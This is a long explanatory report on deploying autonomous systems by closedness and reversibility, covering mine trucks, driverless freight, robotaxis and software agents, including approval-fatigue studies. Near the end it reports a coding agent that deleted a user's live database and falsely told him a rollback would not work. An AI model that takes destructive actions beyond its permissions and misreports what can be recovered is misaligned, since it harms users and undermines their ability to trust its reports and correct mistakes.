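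Company figures also favor driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its automated sites and 2.76 at its other sites. BHP said that its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines with drivers. Most of Rio Tinto's automated sites are in Australia, so differences between countries may explain some of the gap it reported. Driverless trucks probably do collide less often, though the size of the reduction is much less certain, and they clearly hurt fewer of the people who used to drive them.

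### When stopping is not safe

The causes of the incidents matter more to a planner than the totals because they show which kinds of failure the barriers don't prevent. A driver who sees rain slows down and warns the others by radio. The driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect a wet road, so they relied on traction control and on staff lowering the speed limit in the system. They also could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle and braked hard for either.

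Braking itself caused problems, because a truck that lost the network stopped at once and often slid out of its lane. Pascoe and colleagues attribute 38 of the driverless incidents to lost communications. The state regulator's database describes ten cases between 2010 and 2021 in which driverless trucks lost their grip on wet roads. One truck turned sideways and rolled over. In two other cases, a truck hit another driverless truck, with nobody in either. A closed site lets a truck stop almost anywhere, but whether it can brake safely still depends on the condition of the road that day.

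Restarting a driverless truck can be more dangerous than stopping it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, describes a near miss that began when a communications trailer failed. Two driverless trucks lost the network and stopped, as they should, and two workers went to board them and drive them away manually. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary halt, and nobody had suspended them, which would have made them safe to approach. The system's protective zones around nearby pickups were keeping the driverless trucks in place. When staff deactivated the pickups in the system, the zones disappeared, and both trucks returned to autonomous mode and drove forward.

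One worker was already entering a cab, and braked and switched to manual control. The other was about to climb aboard when the horn sounded, and stepped out of the way. The trucks had lights that showed their mode, but the workers did not look at them, possibly because earlier network failures had made such recoveries routine. Every component worked as designed, but the trucks had no means of detecting a person about to board.

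Driverless trucks at two Australian mines have hit other vehicles after a lost network connection returned. In February 2019, a truck at the Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia lost its connection while reversing and stopped. When the connection returned, it detected a parked truck behind it and waited, but then reversed into it. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left his cab during a network failure and was on his way back when the network returned. A driverless truck began reversing and hit the excavator before he could move its arm away, Mining Monthly reported. Nobody was hurt in either case.

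In each case the trucks had stopped safely, then moved again without a reliable check that the area was clear. A metro avoids much of this danger because people seldom walk on the track. In a mine, someone has to go to a stopped truck to find out why it stopped. A sensible rule would prevent a truck that stopped because of a fault from restarting until a named person has confirmed that nobody is near it. This would reduce the mine's production to some extent, especially if its network is unreliable, and the lost production would give the mine a reason to install a better network.

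### Where people and machines meet

The water-cart collision happened at night, while a driverless truck was hauling waste. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* says a controller directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the drivers about it. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a screen showing the truck's path but did not realize the truck was about to turn across the road. He tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

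The immediate mistake was that the digital map did not match the ground. The autonomous trucks navigated by that map, whereas in an ordinary mine an inaccurate map is a nuisance to planners. The industry later introduced software that predicts where human-driven vehicles are heading, so that the trucks can slow down earlier. The same mismatch can arise whenever a bulldozer moves a bank of earth and nobody updates the map.

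The regulator's database lists 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path reserved for a truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. The screens meant to prevent this sometimes contributed. One driver was looking down at the screen, mounted between the front seats, as he approached a truck at an intersection. Another misread a truck's position on the display. In January 2018 a pickup driver crossed in front of a turning truck, passed within ten meters of it and drove on without reporting it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect the driver trusted the truck to stop, and add that the same choice on a slippery road could easily have killed someone.

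A written rule is an even weaker barrier. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. The mine had a rule that machines with drivers must stay out of any lane where a bulldozer was working, but it had no working collision avoidance system. An excavator operator clearing loose rock moved past the end of an earth bank into an active lane. The trainee was looking into a fault on another bulldozer when the one in that lane reversed into the excavator. It kept pushing for about 14 seconds because its programmed destination was on the other side. The operator was unhurt.

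Mines that keep people out altogether seem to do better. In underground metal mines, loaders drive themselves between the rock pile and the dump, and the whole zone is usually closed to pedestrians and other vehicles. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from this equipment, although more than 50 mines had installed it since 2006. Lack of reports is weak evidence, especially since few countries publish detailed incident data. The researchers also heard of cases where someone started a machine in a closed zone while people were working elsewhere in it. Still, the contrast with the open pits is consistent with most of the remaining danger coming from people and machines sharing a road.

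Official rules have been slow to reflect this. Western Australia published a code of practice for the safe use of autonomous mining equipment in 2015. Pascoe and colleagues recommended revising such codes to cover the hazards they had found, including network failures and outdated maps. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed a wider range of mining standards and concluded that the standards paid too little attention to how people and automated machines work together. Testing the trucks alone would not have revealed the hazard behind the near miss after the trailer failed, because the trucks behaved as designed.

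### Building a closed environment

These records support starting in closed environments, provided that "closed" means something measurable. Counting how often people come within reach of a moving machine would rank sites better than checking whether they have a fence. A metro track, an underground loading zone and an open pit all have barriers against the public, but a worker might enter the track once a night, the loading zone once a shift and the pit roads hundreds of times a day. These frequencies are illustrative, but a planner could collect the real ones.

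A site can also pay for better containment. An open pit could give water carts and pickups separate roads, install a second communications network so that trucks stop less often, or close the loading area to people while trucks are in it. A site that made these changes would deserve an earlier place in the order. Suppose that a public footpath crosses a quarry's haul road, and that driverless trucks would cause an expected $150,000 of harm a year, mostly to walkers. If moving the path cost $400,000 and reduced the expected harm to $30,000 a year, the work would pay for itself in a little over three years. The quarry might then go ahead of a port that had looked safer at first. These figures are invented, but a regulator could ask any applicant to make the same calculation.

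Closing an underground zone also reduces flexibility, because other crews have to wait or go around it. One mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited abandoned its driverless loaders because its main tunnel was a spiral with tight turns. Human drivers got through, sometimes scraping the walls, but the automated loaders stopped whenever they came too close to a wall. A new mine can be designed with wider turns, whereas widening an old tunnel may cost more than automation saves. New sites will therefore often be better candidates than old ones doing the same work. This applies to metros too, since a new line can include platform gates in its original design.

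Cost also limits where this rule can apply. A city could make its bus routes as closed as a metro by adding separate track, gates at every stop and a control center, but that would mean paying for something close to a metro, and most bus routes don't carry enough people to justify it. Closing off most highways, farm tracks and delivery rounds would also be too expensive to justify, so vehicles there have to cope with whatever else is on the road.

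## What changes when autonomous vehicles leave closed sites for public roads?

Logistics companies run autonomous vehicles at almost every level of enclosure, from robots on fenced warehouse floors to trucks on motorways, so freight shows what changes at each step from closed sites to public roads. The speeds below are approximate.

| Setting | Speed | What is new | Can the vehicle stop where it is? |
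|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced warehouse floor | Walking pace | Workers picking goods at the edge | Yes |
| Port or truck yard | Under 20 mph | Weather, visiting drivers, people on foot among trailers | Almost always |
| Private industrial road | 10–20 mph | Other firms' vehicles, dust, unpaved surfaces | Usually |
| Fixed short route between depots | 25–45 mph | Pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights | Often, though it may block a junction |
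| Motorway | 55–75 mph | Fast traffic, debris, roadworks, help far away | Often not, unless it reaches the shoulder |

Highways and city streets are difficult for autonomous vehicles in different ways, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) considers self-driving more mature on highways than in dense cities. It expects the first big effect on freight to come from trips between depots, because those routes are predictable. Yet there were about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide in 2025, when driverless trucks were only starting commercial work on public roads. Unexpected events are more frequent per mile on city streets than on highways, but a taxi travelling at 25 mph can usually deal with one by stopping.

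Companies have not moved through the settings in order either. Gatik, which hauls goods between warehouses and shops, removed the drivers from two trucks on a seven-mile public route for Walmart in Arkansas in 2021, three years before the first driverless sand truck crossed a Texas oilfield.

### Warehouses and yards

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry shelves across a fenced floor to workers who stand at the edge and pick out the goods. Studies disagree about whether this makes the work safer. *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organization Reveal, used the company's internal records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at warehouses with robots. Amazon reported the opposite for 2022, with 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries that caused missed work at its robotic sites. *Lucy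 and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that severe injuries were about 40% lower with robots, but milder ones were 77% higher.

The last result may explain some of the dispute. Workers who no longer walk the aisles are less likely to fall or be hit by a forklift, but they pick more items an hour and repeat the same few movements. The comparisons also cover different years and classes of injury, and the robotic sites mostly handle small goods, so some of the difference may come from the goods or the targets. Whatever the cause, fencing off the robots does not prevent strained shoulders. A planner who counted only collisions with robots would rate these warehouses as nearly harmless and miss the injuries that depend on how fast the robots bring the shelves.

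In ports and yards, autonomous vehicles also encounter people on foot. Container terminals can keep pedestrians out of the automated area, as underground mines do. In an ordinary truck yard, someone has to walk between vehicles to check a trailer or connect its brake lines. Vehicles can stop easily there, but starting again is dangerous, as it was when the mine trucks moved off after their network returned.

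### Sand trucks in the Permian Basin

Atlas Energy Solutions delivers the sand that drillers pump into wells in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. The trucks use self-driving software from Kodiak, a California company. The first driverless delivery, on May 2, 2024, covered 21 miles of private road in two hours and seven minutes, according to CCJ's *Kodiak Robotics makes first driverless haul on Texas oilfield* (2024). The truck never exceeded 15 mph, and other traffic on these roads averages less than 20 mph.

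By the end of March 2026, the operation had grown to 28 trucks, which had made about 7,000 deliveries over 15 routes shared with conventional vehicles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* (2026). By the end of September, the fleet had 37 trucks and about 58,000 paid hours without anyone in the cab, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. If the trucks still averaged 10 mph, those hours would amount to about 580,000 miles.

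Hours and deliveries measure exposure, not harm. The US government requires companies to report automated vehicle crashes only on publicly accessible roads, so a collision on a private lease road need not appear in the federal data. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the fleet's record, which may well be excellent.

### Driverless freight on motorways

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, skipped the private roads. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and had passed 100,000 driverless miles by October, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that its trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Paxton does not say whether all of those miles were driverless, but the total is far too low to include Aurora's earlier testing with safety drivers.

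For most of this time, Aurora's "driverless" trucks carried an observer in the cab at the request of the truck maker, Paccar. The observer was not supposed to drive but could have intervened, which makes the record harder to interpret. Aurora (2025) told investors that a new set of trucks would run without an observer from the second quarter of 2026. Paxton dates their release to around the end of August.

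AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock Q3 2025 Earnings Recap* (2025) reports "zero safety incidents" in the first 100,000 miles but does not define an incident. Even a perfect record to June 2026 would be very little evidence about deaths. A large truck in the United States is involved in a fatal crash about once every 57 million miles, so an average human-driven fleet would have had less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash over 440,000 miles.

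The miles driven by driverless trucks on public roads may soon grow faster than anyone can study them. Aurora (2026) expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Its busiest truck drove nearly 18,000 miles in one month of 2025. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover nearly 3.6 million miles a month, about eight times the company's total up to June.

Kodiak plans to start on the motorway with a small pilot, a daily service for IKEA using five trucks with no one in the cab on 219 miles of Interstate 45 in Texas (Wallace, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). In September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported the company's claim that its trucks already complete the run without the observer taking control. At the start of December, Kodiak was close to launching but had not yet done so (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak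 AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026).

Speed changes what a truck must do when something breaks. If it slows by 4 meters per second every second, an illustrative rate for a loaded truck, it needs about 6 meters to stop from 15 mph and about 106 meters from 65 mph. On a motorway it also has to leave the lane, so it should be able to find the shoulder, check for traffic and steer across even if a sensor has failed. It therefore needs backup steering, brakes, computers and sensors good enough to finish the maneuver. A driverless truck also needs another way to warn the cars behind, since there is no driver to put out warning triangles.

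### Taxis on city streets

Waymo's taxis have by far the best-measured record on public roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the taxis' crashes up to January 2025 against estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo employs most of the researchers, but the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* reviewed the work and the company publishes its crash data. The estimate for serious injuries is based on a handful of crashes, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger. The overall reduction in injuries is much too large to be explained by the choice of benchmark.

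The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025. The best evidence that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers therefore comes from lighter vehicles at lower speeds than those of freeway freight. It shows that good results are possible on public roads, but not whether a 40-ton truck at 65 mph will achieve them.

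On city streets, an autonomous vehicle can also cause harm by pulling over when something goes wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Clearing the lane is the right response to many faults, but here it made her injuries worse.

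During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's taxis encountered hundreds of dark traffic lights. The taxis could treat each one as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said that a surge in these requests caused delays, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Dozens of taxis stopped at once can hold up a fire engine. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends partly on how many vehicles a company runs on the same software, and testing one vehicle would not reveal this risk.

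*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Nearly half of its miles now carry no passenger. These miles still expose everyone else on the road to crash risk, so a count of rides would understate the exposure.

### What carries over from one road to another?

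Before removing the driver, a company usually prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough in defined conditions. Kodiak AI (2026) uses one AI architecture everywhere but writes a separate safety case for each environment, and says its motorway case builds on the one for the Permian Basin. Some of the evidence from the Permian Basin should transfer well to motorways.

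Evidence about hardware reliability transfers most clearly from closed sites to public roads. Tens of thousands of hours in desert heat and dust show how often cameras, computers and steering motors fail, and a paved motorway is probably gentler on them. Some of the brake testing transfers too. In early 2026 the companies demonstrated triple trailers weighing more than 135 tons, over three times the usual US highway limit, so the oilfield is harder than the motorway in some respects. But tests with heavy loads at low speed do not show how brakes behave after repeated stops from 65 mph.

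Only part of the remote support used on closed sites transfers to public roads. The same staff, radio links and routine for sending a mechanic can serve both, but remote staff have much less time to respond on a motorway. If a remote worker needs five seconds to understand a problem, a truck travels 22 meters in that time at 10 mph and 145 meters at 65 mph. On the motorway, remote staff can advise a truck that has already stopped, but they are too slow to prevent a crash.

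Most traffic in an oilfield is there for work, and most of it is slow. Driving on lease roads does little to prepare a system for what it may meet on public roads, such as a motorcyclist riding between lanes, a burst tire in the road, a car going the wrong way, or a police officer waving traffic onto the shoulder.

Leaving a closed site also makes it harder to protect against the AI's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI with simpler "guards" that engineers can fully understand. In a metro, the signaling system is such a guard because it holds a train back without recognizing anything. On a public road, a guard that prevents collisions must first detect the other vehicles, which usually takes more AI. The guard may then miss the same unlit trailer as the driving software. Different types of sensors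 and separately developed software reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Experience has also moved from public roads to closed sites. Kodiak had tested on highways with safety drivers for years, and its chief executive, Don Burnette, said in FleetOwner's *Trucking's 'driverless era' revs up* (2024) that the first oilfield delivery used the company's highway trucks. Kodiak thus developed its technology under supervision on harder roads before running it without a driver on easier ones. This approach is attractive to planners because supervised driving records rare events while a person is there to catch mistakes.

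### Why a clean record says little about other roads

A vehicle's failure rate in a domain depends on how often it meets each kind of situation and how often it mishandles that kind:

failures per mile = Σ over situations (encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter)

Suppose a truck fails to steer safely around one in every 1,000 broken-down vehicles it meets. On private roads, where it meets one every 10,000 miles, it would meet 50 in 500,000 miles and have about a 95% chance of passing them all safely. On a motorway, where it meets one every 50 miles, it would meet 10,000 in the same distance and fail about ten times. These numbers are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that the truck steers around obstacles as well at 65 mph as at 15 mph.

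The clean half-million miles would be real evidence that the truck is safe on private roads. They would be little evidence of how it handles broken-down vehicles, because it encountered so few, and no evidence of how it handles situations it never encountered. Total mileage therefore matters less for predicting safety in a new domain than the number of times the truck has encountered each situation that will be common there. A company that wanted credit for its earlier driving could publish those numbers.

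A weakness of this kind can persist through an enormous number of miles. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 taxis because the taxis had been driving past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had tried to fix the fault. By then the company's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles, with far fewer injuries than human drivers. A fleet can have this fault and still cause few injuries overall, because stopped school buses make up a tiny share of the situations a taxi meets.

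Supervised runs on the new road are better evidence than any number of unsupervised runs elsewhere, so Kodiak's tests on Interstate 45 are more relevant to its launch than the 58,000 hours in the oilfield. The company also tracks the share of claims and evidence in its safety case that is essentially complete, which rose from 84% in February 2026 to 99% by early November. This does not mean that the truck is 99% safe, and according to Wallace the remaining work included checks on the primary and backup controls. The measure also cannot include a hazard that nobody has listed, such as the broken cable on Yokohama's driverless train.

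### Small steps and large changes

Operators argue for widening operating conditions gradually. Aurora approved driverless operation at night in July 2025, added a 600-mile route to El Paso that autumn and had ten routes by February 2026. It also planned to start serving customers' own sites, which can take trucks off the motorway and onto local roads. The company can test each small change with people on board, and if failures increase, engineers know what to check first.

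The effects of successive changes multiply. If each of eight changes raised the failure rate by 25%, no single increase would look alarming, but the final rate would be about six times the first. These figures are illustrative, and better software may lower the rate just as fast. A company that compared each step only with the previous one would not know whether the rate had risen or fallen overall. To find out, it would have to keep comparing with the starting point, or with human drivers on the same roads.

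Difficult conditions can also occur together on public roads. Darkness, rain, roadworks, heavy traffic and crosswinds can each be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations. Testing with none of them and then with each one alone covers six. A truck that handles rain, darkness and roadworks separately may still fail in all three at once, since wet roads reflect headlights and hide the temporary lane markings.

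Formal limits help when they are specific enough that widening them at all requires a new decision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, restricted Amazon-owned Zoox's robotaxis to listed roads, with speed caps of 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in nearby Foster City and 45 mph around Las Vegas. Kodiak's separate safety cases could have a similar effect, as long as the company does not stretch the definition of one environment to include the next.

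Companies can also grow by moving into other remote industries instead of onto public roads. Burnette told Tech Brew (2025) that Kodiak had discussed logging, which involves remote work on rough roads, and that mining was another possibility. Both are more like oilfield work than motorway driving is, and both put fewer members of the public at risk. Long-haul freight offers more money, though, and Kodiak expects it to make up most of its trucks eventually. The company aims to have 200 trucks of all kinds running unsupervised by the end of 2027 and 5,000 by the end of 2029. Even in the Permian Basin, Aurora agreed to supply 30 trucks to haul sand on public roads and highways for up to 20 hours a day each, according to the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT.

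Driving in a wider range of conditions raises the failure rate by an unknown amount, and adding vehicles multiplies the resulting failures. A company could avoid doing both at once by keeping the number of trucks fixed while it added night driving or a new road, then adding trucks only after the failure rate under the new conditions had settled. Running five trucks on Interstate 45 would fit this rule if the company waited for the results before adding a sixth.

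## Should autonomy go first where actions can be undone, as in software?

A company can take its trucks off a motorway if they crash too often, but it cannot undo the crashes. Software mistakes are easier to reverse because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. If an agent breaks a program, someone can usually restore yesterday's copy within minutes. The third rule would therefore give autonomy first to work in which people can undo mistakes.

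Reversibility matters most for new systems, because nobody yet knows how they fail. If each mistake takes ten minutes to repair, a company can tolerate a hundred of them while it learns. But people use "reversible" in three senses, and a lot of software work is reversible only in the first.

### Three kinds of reversal

Undoing an action means returning whatever the agent changed to its earlier state. For example, an engineer might restore a deleted file, cancel a meeting or revoke a permission.

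An action's effects are often harder to undo than the action itself. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the company can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient still has the list. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions past incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A good backup can restore a deleted database, but strangers who have read a patient's record will still know what it says.

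Whether people can withdraw a deployment and go back to doing the work without the system depends on what they gave up when they adopted it. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers and cancelled its old accounting software cannot simply switch off the agent that replaced them. The latest version of Singapore's framework for agents also warns that employees can lose their working skills, which leaves a business vulnerable when an agent stops.

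An agent can be easy to switch off even when its mistakes can't be undone, and the reverse is also possible. A hospital could switch off an agent that was leaking records in a minute but never get the leaked records back. A payroll agent might make only mistakes that the next payment can correct, yet be impossible to withdraw in the week before payday.

### What is the ability to withdraw worth?

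Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open by studying projects that would permanently destroy a natural area, first in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it, and by the second period will know whether development was a good idea. Because development can't be undone, only preserving the land keeps both choices open, and the extra value of doing so is called option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. It exists even when the planner isn't cautious and compares only average outcomes.

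The same reasoning applies to autonomous systems. Suppose a deployment earns 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and then it loses 60 in the second period if it is still running. A planner who waits learns by the second period whether it is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, able to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 18 |
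| Deploy now, unable to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 |

Given the same chance of harm, the planner should deploy now if withdrawal is possible and wait if it is not.

Fisher's formula shows where the value of waiting comes from:

option value = E[max(deploy, stay out)] − max(E[deploy], E[stay out])

E stands for the expected value, and both terms refer to the second period. A planner who will know the truth by then deploys only in the good case and expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. A planner who expects to learn nothing must use the average, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, and so does not deploy and gets 0. The option value is therefore 8. Someone who forgot that waiting brings information would put the option value at 0 and deploy irrevocably, because 6 is more than 0. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself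 included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages in this way.

Withdrawing a system almost always causes some loss, and a harmful system usually does some damage before anyone withdraws it. If the early damage is *h* and the loss from withdrawal is *w*, deploying now is worth 18 − 0.2 × (*h* + *w*), which beats waiting as long as *h* + *w* is less than 50. The two losses count equally, so an easy off switch should not reassure a planner if the system can leak something valuable before anyone uses the switch.

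The example also assumes that a planner can learn by waiting. Sometimes other companies' experience or further tests provide the answer, but some faults only appear in use. If waiting taught nothing, it would be worth 0, and even the irrevocable deployment would look better. A pilot is another way to learn. At a tenth of full size, it would earn 1 in the first period, and if it revealed the truth and people could withdraw it without loss, it would be worth 1 + 8 = 9.

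### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, a researcher on aligning AI with what people want, calls a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions makes much difference, so that only average performance over a long period counts. Undoing individual mistakes hardly matters in such a situation. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the mistakes add up to much.

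In the formal version, the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, should grow no faster than

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Here *ρ* is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions would bring only about ten times the shortfall. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simpler learning systems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

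The useful part for a planner is *ρ* × *k*, the maximum loss before a correction arrives. If an agent can refund up to $20 at a time (*ρ*) and makes 500 decisions before staff can correct it (*k*), it can waste at most $10,000. If it can also delete a customer database worth $2 million, *ρ* is 100,000 times larger, and retraining the agent would not restore the database. These figures are invented, but an operator can set real limits by capping the size of each transaction and the number the agent may make before someone reviews the results.

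Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate a research problem and did not expect the real world to satisfy it. He also noted that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Retraining corrects only the mistakes people recognize, and software errors can go unnoticed.

### What software agents are doing

Software was the first field to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each call from its context.

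Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That last figure is encouraging, but it measures calls rather than tasks. If each job took 50 calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs would include at least one irreversible call. Real calls are not independent, so the true share could be very different. Claude also judged each call on its own and often could not have known whether a backup existed. The sample overrepresents long jobs with many file edits, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The data cover only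 one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved. Human involvement was also lower for the most complex tasks, where it might have been more useful, at 67%, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code.

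Stein's data cover agents from many companies. He collected 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analyzing them, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are a rough measure of use because a developer can download a tool and never run it, and the data omit companies' private tools. Even so, they show a clear shift toward agents that can alter the systems they work on. An agent that only reads can leak information, but it leaves nothing to restore.

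Agents also appear to be moving closer to live systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes releasing it and running it on servers, rose from 14% to 21%. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average.

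Software therefore counts as more than one domain under this rule. Editing code in a test copy is among the most reversible kinds of work, while running the finished program is less reversible because it involves customers, payments and private data. Some of the software that agents write is itself AI, and the effects of a mistake there are harder to confine to one program.

### Does asking for approval help?

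One safeguard is to let agents act alone when an action is reversible and make them ask first when it isn't. How well this works depends on whether people read the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

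The testers weren't risking their own files, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check. But the fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment is hard to explain without fatigue. People also seem to pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

A good argument for sorting actions by reversibility is that people would have fewer requests to review. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, a person who reviews only those would get eight requests instead of 1,000, and might actually read them. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the system can tell which actions are irreversible.

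In August 2026 Anthropic began applying a version of this rule to most of its individual and team customers. New Claude Code sessions now run by default without asking the user to approve each action, while the automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This approach grants autonomy action by action within a single job. But the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

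### Sorting tasks in Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework to guide companies that want to use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and it published version 1.5 in May. IMDA asks these companies to consider several factors, including whether the agent's actions can be reversed, how much error the work can tolerate, and whether the agent can change data or only read it. The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It also warns that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention.

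Dayos divided its IT tickets into three tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a person could review each step. It classed the first tier as fully reversible and the second as partly reversible. The second tier includes changes to the chart of accounts, the list of categories in a company's ledger. A wrong entry there is easy to correct but may already have gone into a report.

The question about review keeps the scheme practical, because a task might be risky enough to need review but happen too fast or run too long for anyone to review it properly. A company would then have to keep the task away from the agent or split it into smaller steps.

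Some of the scores should be reconsidered. Dayos put access requests in the fully reversible tier, presumably because an engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but by then the person may already have read or copied sensitive data. A password reset has the same problem if an impostor requested it. Both actions can be reversed, but their effects may not be, so the right tier depends on what the account can open. Access to payroll, for example, should not be in the same tier as access to the canteen menu.

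The whole deployment is also harder to reverse than individual tickets. Dayos retired its previous ticketing software within 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in license fees. If the agent performed badly, the company would have to buy and set up a replacement while requests piled up. The case study reports the savings but no error rate, so it offers a useful method for sorting tasks but little evidence of how safe the result was.

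### When the undo button fails

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database to an earlier state, called a rollback, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive said the product had backups that users could restore with one click, according to NDTV (2025). The company then began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

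The action was reversible all along, but the user did not know this, and the agent wrongly said it could not be undone. A company should therefore test whether it can restore its data by restoring some of it before the agent starts work, rather than rely on the agent's answer after an accident.

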